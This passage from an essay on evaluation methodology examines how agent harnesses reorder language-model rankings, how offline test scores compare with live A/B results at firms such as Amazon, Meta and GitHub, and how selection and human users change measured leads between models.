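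Whole harnesses differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate a cause from such transcripts. Wang and colleagues therefore built a simple harness in which they could switch off one feature at a time. On web browser tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded 44 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 18 per cent. When the researchers switched off the display of a plan of the remaining steps, Qwen's score stayed the same, but GPT-OSS's fell almost to zero and its typical run shrank from about 176 turns to 63. Removing the plan widened the gap between the models from 26 percentage points to about 44 but did not change their order.

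Both models failed nearly every browser task when old history wasn't summarized, because the history exceeded a length limit that the researchers had deliberately set low. The commercial harnesses summarized history in only 2 to 5 per cent of runs, so summarizing can't explain much of the difference between them.

### Studies in which the order held

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 36 research and engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster, with two to twelve hours for each. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness and in OpenCode, three times per task. The models ranked in that order in all three settings, both by average score and by the best of three runs.

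Claude's own harness is Claude Code, so Claude ran in only two harnesses. The gaps between models were also larger than the effects of changing the harness. In Claude Code, Claude averaged 0.739 and GPT 0.663 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.076. Moving GPT to its own harness raised its score by 0.019, a quarter of that gap. Kimi gained more, 0.055, but stayed last.

Liu and Han used repeated runs on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified to judge whether a change of harness matters. Running the same model in the same harness again changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13 per cent, while changing the model changed 26 per cent. Most of these changes cancel out in the total score.

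On 445 easier problems from the same benchmark, four models ranked in the same order in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The agent software most clearly affected Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that hits the length limit, and 34 of this model's runs ended that way, of which 33 failed. Qwen3.8-27B's lead over the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B shrank from 8.5 points in Claude Code to 3.5 in OpenCode.

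Seven models attempted the 45 hard problems. When repeated runs were averaged, six of them kept the same order in all three harnesses, and only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed position relative to the others. In OpenCode, it solved 27 problems in each of two runs, while HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24. In mini-SWE-agent, it solved 21 and 20, while HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24. The reversal appeared in both runs, so chance variation between runs is a less likely cause. But both runs used the same 45 problems, so the choice of problems could still have caused it.

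A single run can be misleading even on the larger set. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the 445 problems, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### Fifty-two thousand runs

The largest of these studies found many more changes in the models' ranking. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory analysed 52,168 runs. They ran four models in each of four harnesses on four benchmarks, and three of those models in the same harnesses on two benchmarks that required reading images. Each configuration attempted every task four times.

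They give one example of a reversal, on a set of 45 programming problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview led MiniMax M3 by 36 per cent to 31 in Codex, but MiniMax led by 63 to 32 in OpenCode. As with Claude and GPT, the gap changed greatly, but one of the two leads, here DeepSeek's in Codex, is small enough to be luck.

The study's results on LOCA-Bench, which has 75 tasks that require planning over very long records, are a stronger case. In Codex, MiniMax scored 87 and Kimi K2.7 scored 54. In the Pi harness (written PI above), the order reversed on the same tasks, and Kimi led by 34 to 13. Even if the four attempts at each task are cautiously counted as one, these leads are 4.8 and 3.2 standard errors, well above the threshold for a crossover.

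Counting changes of order as before, from the study's average scores, gives the following rates.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Models | Comparisons in which two models changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Customer services | 4 | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 4 | 19% |
| SWE-bench-45 | Repairing software | 4 | 27% |
| AgentSkillOS | Producing files with a library of skills | 3 | 50% |
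| LOCA-Bench | Planning over long records | 4 | 52% |
| ClawMark | Office work over several days | 3 | 61% |

Overall, the order changed in 34 per cent of comparisons, and on the last three benchmarks the ranking in one harness did not predict the ranking in another. However, DeepSeek came first on Terminal-Bench 2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came last on VitaBench in every harness.

Some of the largest changes came from runs that didn't finish properly. MiniMax scored 36 on AgentSkillOS in Codex, behind Qwen, though it beat Qwen in the other three harnesses. Just over a third of its Codex runs ended normally with a result the scoring software could use, and those runs averaged about 95.

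Wang and colleagues found much the same in medicine. On their tests of clinical calculation and of finding facts in long records, harnesses usually differed far more in how often a run produced an answer than in how good the answers were. A model that gives better answers can therefore rank lower if it finishes fewer runs. For example, if model A solves 60 per cent of the tasks it finishes and model B solves 50 per cent, A ranks higher when both finish everything. But if A finishes only 70 per cent of its runs in a particular harness and B finishes all of them, A solves 42 per cent overall and B solves 50.

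Unfinished runs don't explain Kimi's low score on ClawMark. Nearly all of its runs in Codex and Pi ended normally, yet it scored 12, compared with 70 in OpenCode. In 40 per cent of the Pi runs, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that it was about to act but then sent no action. Those runs scored barely lower than the others, so this fault can't explain the gap, and the cause of the gap remains unclear.

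### Why the studies disagree

The tasks alone can't explain the disagreement, because the Shanghai study used the same 45 hard programming problems as Liu and Han. The studies also shared one configuration, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, which solved 11 problems in each of Liu and Han's runs and an average of 10 in the Shanghai study. The other models and most of the harnesses differed. In the Shanghai study, Kimi solved 49 per cent of the problems in OpenCode and 11 per cent in Codex. No model in Liu and Han's study had nearly as wide a range.

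At the other extreme, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, picked three models because they were nearly tied on a public leaderboard. They ran them twice on 100 programming problems in a bare harness, an improved one and a full one with checks and recovery. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models in any one harness were within 5 points of each other. A pair of models changed order between two harnesses in six of nine comparisons. Six is the most possible with three models and three harnesses, and three random rankings would produce it 47 per cent of the time.

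| Study | Models × harnesses | Runs per task | Changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 3 or 4 × 4 | 4 | 34% |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 5 × 4 | 1 | 22% |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard problems | 7 × 3 | 1 to 3 | 5% |
| Liu and Han, 445 problems | 4 × 3 | 1 or 2 | 0% |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 3 | 0% |

The rates depend on how far apart the models' scores are and on whether any model in the grid works badly with a particular harness. Models with widely separated scores swap ranks only when a harness severely handicaps one of them, as Codex did to Kimi. Most changes of harness preserve a clear lead, but an occasional one reverses it, and a model's score in another harness is of little use in predicting which changes will do so.

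*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a smaller test of four models in five harnesses, using 156 cases about banking rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when the harness included a reviewer, following the rules in 93.6 per cent of cases. It ranked last, with 82.1 per cent, when it had to find the rules by searching. This drop in score is statistically significant, but the uncertainty ranges of models next to each other in the ranking overlap, so the paper treats the changes in rank only as a warning.

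### How much of the variation comes from the harness

In the largest medical comparison, Wang and colleagues ran each of five models in each of five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times per task, for a total of 8,025 runs. The models' general strength accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in scores, the harness for 12 per cent, the interaction between model and harness for 12 per cent, and differences between repeated runs for 18 per cent.

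Only the interaction between model and harness and the luck of individual runs can reorder the models. Without luck, the correlation between the models' scores in two harnesses is about 58/(58 + 12), or 0.83, and by the swap formula 19 per cent of model pairs would change order. With the luck of a single run included, the correlation falls to 0.66 and the share of pairs rises to 27 per cent. These figures are rough because the percentages behind them are averages over four very different kinds of task. On finding facts in long patient records, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in scores.

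Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that when leading models are close in strength and the tasks are long, the harness often matters more than the model. In their grid, scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. Wang and colleagues found more variation between models than between harnesses on all four kinds of medical task. Both results depend heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers included. On the patient records, variation between harnesses was 0.64 times the variation between models with all five models, but 1.45 times with only three.

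*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents on nine benchmarks. It estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two harnesses. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. If these behave like ordinary correlations, 45 per cent of model pairs would swap order between harnesses on Online-Mind2Web and 18 per cent on CORE-Bench Hard. The estimates are very uncertain because six of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. The range for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.58.

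More tasks would barely help. Suppose the models' general strength has variance $\sigma_M^2$ and their interaction with the harness has variance $\sigma_{MA}^2$. With $n_a$ harnesses and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the models' ranking can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}.$$

If the interaction has half the variance of general strength, the limit on reliability is 0.67 with one harness, 0.80 with two and 0.89 with four. On the real benchmarks, infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

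### Scoring the model and harness together

A ranking of complete systems is much more reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 for pairs of model and harness, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. A ranking of pairs includes how well each model fits its harness, which is a source of error in a ranking of models.

Several of these teams therefore propose reporting scores for the model and harness together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every result to include a "Harness Card" listing the tools, time and step limits, treatment of history, retry rules, checks, records kept and permissions. To compare models, evaluators would either run them all in one disclosed harness or test at least two models in at least two harnesses. Liu and Han add that any difference between harnesses should be reported alongside a repeat of the same configuration. Wang and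 colleagues also ask for the share of runs that produced an answer.

Testing every model in a single standard harness would be simpler, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as a valid design, but the resulting ranking is specific to that harness. The victories of *P. aurelia* in Gause's book were similarly tied to one condition, since they all came from cultures fed on one bacterium. Separating the model from the harness is artificial for customers who buy Claude Code or Codex as sold, and the relevant score for them is the pair's. A firm that builds its own harness won't find its pairing in any published table, and has to test the models itself.

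Disclosure costs little, but testing several harnesses can be expensive. Based on the prices that Li, Zhou and colleagues report, running Claude and GPT once through the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in OpenHands cost about $1,160. Running them in PI as well, which gives the smallest grid that Zhang, Xu and colleagues would accept, brought the total to about $2,730. All 66 configurations cost about $20,200, with one counted run per task. These runs still don't settle whether Claude's lead in OpenHands is real. If the true lead is 8 points and the two models' results differ on a quarter of the tasks, an evaluator would need about 235 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which would cost roughly $4,300 in that harness alone.

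Cheaper tests that use few tasks give less reliable results. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 customer-service tasks in one harness and 6 in another, which is a large difference in score but only four tasks. Hardy and colleagues suggest saving money by running fewer tasks without reducing variety. The full runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost more than $47,000, and they estimate that spreading tasks evenly over the nine benchmarks would rank models about as reliably for $19,000.

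Harnesses also change quickly. According to a study cited by Liu and Han, popular ones get more than two new versions a day, so a published score may describe a version that few people still use. The study also found no significant gain in score over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, although its token use nearly doubled.

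## Rankings before release and in real use

Even when researchers changed the software around the models, they still chose the tasks and scored the answers themselves. To find out which system does better in use, companies run A/B tests, in which they randomly split their users into groups, give each group a different version, and compare what the users do. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on software that picks products or stories for people, such a live test typically takes weeks. Companies therefore use offline tests, which score a system on stored data, to choose the few versions worth trying live. According to the primer, though, offline and live results often correlate weakly or not at all.

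### Popular stories and purchased goods

In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy in offline tests but the worst on the live Swiss news site. Systems that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised the share of readers who clicked by up to 35 per cent.

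The two tests probably measured different things. An offline test of this kind usually rewards a system for predicting which story a reader opened next. Popular stories are a safe guess, but many readers would have found them without help. A live recommendation succeeds only if somebody clicks on it. The reversal could come from the change in conditions, the change in what counts as success, or both. To predict live results better, a follow-up, *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, added measures of how varied and surprising the recommendations were.

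An experiment at the online shop OTTO isolates the change in how success is measured. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) randomly split the shop's visitors into five groups and showed each group about 5.3 million recommendations. All five groups got recommendations from the same model, but each with a different balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. The offline measure was recall, the share of cases in which the item a shopper clicked next was among the model's top 20.

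Settings with higher recall got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks led to an order. For each 1 per cent rise in recall, the click rate rose by 0.9 per cent and the share of clicks that led to an order fell by 0.2 per cent. Both results came from the same shop, shoppers and two weeks, so the ranking of the settings reverses only because the measure changes. Multiplying the two effects gives about 0.7 per cent more orders for each 1 per cent rise in recall, so ranking the settings by orders per click would tend to favour those that sold less.

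The best evidence that a ranking can carry over to live use comes from Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of models that order search results. The live test merged each pair's results into one list and counted what customers bought. The offline test replayed about two million recent searches and scored each model by how near the top it placed the products customers had bought.

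The best offline measures ranked the live winner higher in 107 of the 114 pairs. Four of the seven disagreements were among the 13 pairs whose live difference was not statistically significant, so chance may explain those four.

The researchers then scored the same models on the same searches by estimating how likely customers were to buy each product when they saw it, rather than by counting purchases. Agreement with the live test dropped to between 62 and 75 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The estimate corrects for how often and how prominently the site had displayed a product, whereas the live test counted units sold without this correction.

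Amazon's offline test also changed the conditions very little, because the researchers replayed the searches shortly after customers had made them. The result shows that a ranking can hold in live use when both the conditions and the measure stay close to those of the test. It is less reassuring for a buyer whose work differs from the benchmark.

In a study of about 150 models, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez of the travel site Booking.com found that a better-performing model does not necessarily bring in more business (*150 successful machine learning models*, 2019). Sometimes the old and new models give most customers the same result, so few people can notice an improvement. In other cases a model attracts more clicks but not more bookings. The company also lost about 0.5 per cent of conversions when it deliberately slowed its site by about 30 per cent, so a slightly more accurate but much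 slower model could do better in offline tests but worse on the live site.

### Assistants in live experiments

Meta has compared offline scores with live results for a conversational assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate from a conversation whether the user would come back within six hours. Before each live experiment, they ran the candidate versions on 4,832 stored cases and averaged the classifier's scores. The live experiments measured users' engagement over seven days.

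The table covers 113 comparisons from eight experiments, each between a candidate and the version it might replace. A prediction counts only if the difference in scores was larger than its margin of error.

| | Comparisons | Significant live difference | Predictions | Right | Opposite to the live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different capability tiers | 35 | 35 | 32 | 1 | 31 |
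| Models from the same tier | 78 | 33 | 40 | 23 | 0 |

Within a tier, no prediction contradicted a significant live result, although 17 of the 40 predictions were about differences that the live experiment could not confirm. Between tiers, the classifier's score was almost always wrong, and in an earlier batch of five experiments it was wrong in all 22 such comparisons. An evaluator who had compared only models from the same tier would not have seen this problem, much as Gause could not have seen the effect of the bacterium by comparing his three media, which all contained it.

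A reversal this consistent is still useful for prediction. Li, Nath and colleagues had already used older experiments to fit a formula that combined the score with the models' tiers and two other features, and they applied it unchanged to both batches. In the later batch, all 33 of its predictions between tiers were right. Within tiers, it was right in 25 of 42 cases, hardly better than the score alone.

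Comparisons in the same experiment often share a model, so the 31 failures are not all independent evidence. Returning to an assistant is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since a user may come back because the first answer didn't work. The study shows that an offline score can systematically predict the wrong winner, but it doesn't show that users got worse help from the higher-scoring models.

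GitHub's results are less clear. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026) tried 24 candidate versions of a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. They stopped four experiments early, mostly because the candidates were clearly doing worse, and compared offline and live results for the other 20. The work had two phases, each with a different existing system as the baseline. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

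| Offline measure | Live measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on replayed editing sessions | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score on replayed editing sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Acceptances per rejection in a simulated live test | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Acceptances per rejection in a simulated live test | Characters accepted and kept for 30 seconds | 0.06 | −0.55 |
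| How often the model suggested nothing | Characters accepted and kept for 30 seconds | 0.24 | −0.31 |

Candidates that scored higher on the replayed sessions had more of their suggestions dismissed. Gong and colleagues think the score may partly reflect how often a candidate makes suggestions, because more suggestions give users more to accept and more to dismiss. A team trying to minimize dismissals would have done better to reverse this ranking. But each correlation comes from only 8 to 10 experiments, and none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of correlations tested, so the changes of sign in the last two rows could easily be chance.

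The editor's software also affected the live results. Users dismissed 12 per cent more suggestions when the final model replaced its predecessors with no other change, but 10 per cent fewer when it came with four changes to the editor. These results came from separate experiments, and neither is significant after correcting for the 12 measures in each. In a more direct comparison, the team kept the model fixed and made only one of the four changes, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing. Dismissals fell by 22 per cent.

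People may not notice differences of this size. The team surveyed about 200 of the most active users in its internal trial of the new model and got 25 replies. Three respondents thought the suggestions had improved, and the other 22 noticed no difference.

### How selection weakens a correlation

Companies rarely release a system that did badly in their own tests. The systems that reach users are therefore more alike than the ones tested, which makes the tests look worse than they are. In this invented example, a company tests ten models, and the last row shows how they would rank if all ten were released.

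| Rank in the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in live use | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.90 across all ten models but 0 among the top four. If the company releases only those four, the test screens out the six weakest models well, but the live data can't show this because they cover only the released models.

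For normally distributed scores there is a formula for the size of this effect. If the correlation across all the candidates is $r$, and choosing by test score reduces the standard deviation of those scores to a fraction $k$ of what it was, the correlation among the released models is

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}.$$

Releasing the top half gives a $k$ of 0.60, and releasing the top tenth gives 0.41.

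| Correlation across all candidates | Top half released | Top tenth released |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The weak correlations at GitHub may partly reflect this, because the team had screened its candidates offline and then left out four whose live tests it stopped. At Amazon, by contrast, 101 of the 114 pairs showed a statistically significant difference in the live test.

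Developers should correct for selection when judging whether a test is worth running, but buyers should not, because they can buy only the released models.

Live experiments also pick the wrong winner sometimes. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) reports that an A/B test can do so more often than an offline test, even though it measures each system more accurately. The reason is that an offline test scores both systems on the same data, so an unusual set of cases tends to raise or lower both scores together. In an A/B test, different people use each system, and the errors are independent. If the two estimates have standard errors $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and their errors have a correlation $c$, the standard error of the difference is

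$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2c\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

Suppose system A is truly 1 point better than system B. In an A/B test with a standard error of 1 point for each system, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, and B comes out ahead about 24 per cent of the time. In an offline test with twice the error for each system but a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the difference has a standard error of 0.9 points, and B comes out ahead about 13 per cent of the time. Using the same stored data for both systems reduces only random error, though. If the data come from different conditions, it does not correct for that difference.

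### The same questions with a person in between

Most live experiments change the tasks, the users and the measure of success together. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) changed much less in *ChatBench*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b each of 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement 50 times. In the main study, 650 paid participants answered such questions with the help of one of the two models. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message, could otherwise use it as they liked, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The measure in both settings was the share of correct answers.

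GPT-4o led by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone. Its lead fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first.

Chang and colleagues point to two causes. Models tested alone received each question in full, with all the answer options, whereas people often left something out or worded the question ambiguously. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes for them to catch. In mathematics, GPT-4o did worse with a person than alone, while Llama did about as well either way.

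Part of the difference between test and use came from the test's format. When the researchers made the models answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the models' accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 points on average. The difference was 10 points when the models could answer freely.

The order of the two models did not change, but one pair is not enough to tell whether a smaller lead would survive. If people reduce every lead to between a fifth and a third of its size, roughly as they did here, no ranking would reverse. If they instead help the weaker model by a fixed 16 to 20 points, any lead smaller than that would reverse.

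*The RealHumanEval* (2024) fits the first possibility better. Programmers completed coding tasks with help from different models, and they generally got more done with models that scored higher on benchmarks. They completed the most tasks with GPT-3.5 and the fewest with the small CodeLlama-7b, which slightly slowed them down. But models with large gaps between their benchmark scores were hard to tell apart by their effects on productivity. When a lead shrinks from 25 points to 5, an evaluator needs roughly 25 times as much data to detect it equally reliably.

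Some evaluators avoid the cost of testing with people by having another language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that an agent's success rate depended on which model played the user and differed from its success rate with people. Both comparisons kept the agent fixed, so they show that scores from simulated users can mislead, but not whether the ranking of agents would change.

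### Votes in the programmer's editor

Few published studies rank the same language models both on benchmarks and in people's own work, and none seems to do so for safety. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does so for programming, though it is now old. It offered programmers a free code editor add-on that showed two suggestions from different models, one above the other. Programmers could accept either suggestion or ignore both. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

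Chi and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking by giving each model a strength $\beta$ such that the chance of model $i$ beating model $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}.$$

A model whose strength is 0.4 higher than another's should win about 60 per cent of their contests. The researchers compared the ranking with three programming benchmarks and with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

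| Compared with | Spearman's rho | Pairs expected to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Three programming benchmarks | 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 | 47–55% |
| Chatbot Arena, all topics | 0.48 | 33% |
| Chatbot Arena, programming | 0.62 | 28% |

On these figures, the benchmarks were no better than chance at predicting which of two models programmers would prefer. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true agreement could be fairly good. Five of the ten models also had similar strengths, so they were likely to swap places in the rankings by chance.

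Work in the editors differed from the benchmarks in both the tasks and the measure of success. The benchmarks consisted mostly of self-contained problems, scored by whether the code ran correctly. In the editors, only 18 per cent of the work was algorithm design, the kind common in such benchmarks, and programmers typically voted after 7 seconds, usually too soon to have tested the code. The editor ranking may have agreed better with Chatbot Arena because both reflected real use, or only because both reflected what people like at first sight.

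The task did seem to affect the order. When Chi and colleagues compared work on websites and their servers with algorithm problems, the win rate differed by more than 16.6 points in 14 of the 45 pairs of models. It differed that much in only 3 pairs when they compared Python with other programming languages. But if the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have only about 258, with perhaps 46 of them on algorithm problems, so luck could account for some of the differences.

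These votes also depended on a harness. Many of the models were trained to write text from start to finish and did badly at filling a gap in existing code. Chi and colleagues had them repeat some of the surrounding code, then removed the repeated code from the output. In an offline test, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56 to 73 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B's from 7 to 49, which roughly halved the gap between them.

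In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain reports that the company behind the coding tool Cursor builds its own test from its engineers' real requests, and that this test tracks developers' experience more closely than public benchmarks do. He says this is because public benchmarks concentrate on fixing bugs, they penalize some valid solutions, and models may have seen their answers in training. The explanation is plausible, but Jain gives no correlations in the text, and the company has an interest in favoring its own test.

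### Rankings over time

Live results look fairly stable over a few days. Li, Nath and colleagues compared engagement after three and seven days, and no difference that was significant at both times changed direction. The verdict (better, worse or undecided) stayed the same in 88 per cent of 286 comparisons. But four extra days are too few for users to change their habits much. In Chang and colleagues' study, a difference in one habit, whether people tried a question before asking the chatbot, was associated with a lead of 5 points instead of 9.

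The work developers give models changes over months. Jain reports that tasks in Cursor's test roughly doubled in size between its first and third versions, in lines of code and number of files. He also reports that the company replaces tasks every few months to keep up with what developers ask for. A ranking from the first version therefore reflects how models handled tasks about half the size of those in the third.

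A live experiment takes a week or a few weeks, which in Hutchinson's terms is quick compared with changes like these, so a company usually has time to find the better of two systems before the work changes. That result does not establish a lasting ranking. GitHub's experiments can't establish one either, because each compared a single candidate with the system then in use, and the candidates ran in different weeks. None of these studies followed the same set of models in use for many months, and developers may replace the models before anyone can.
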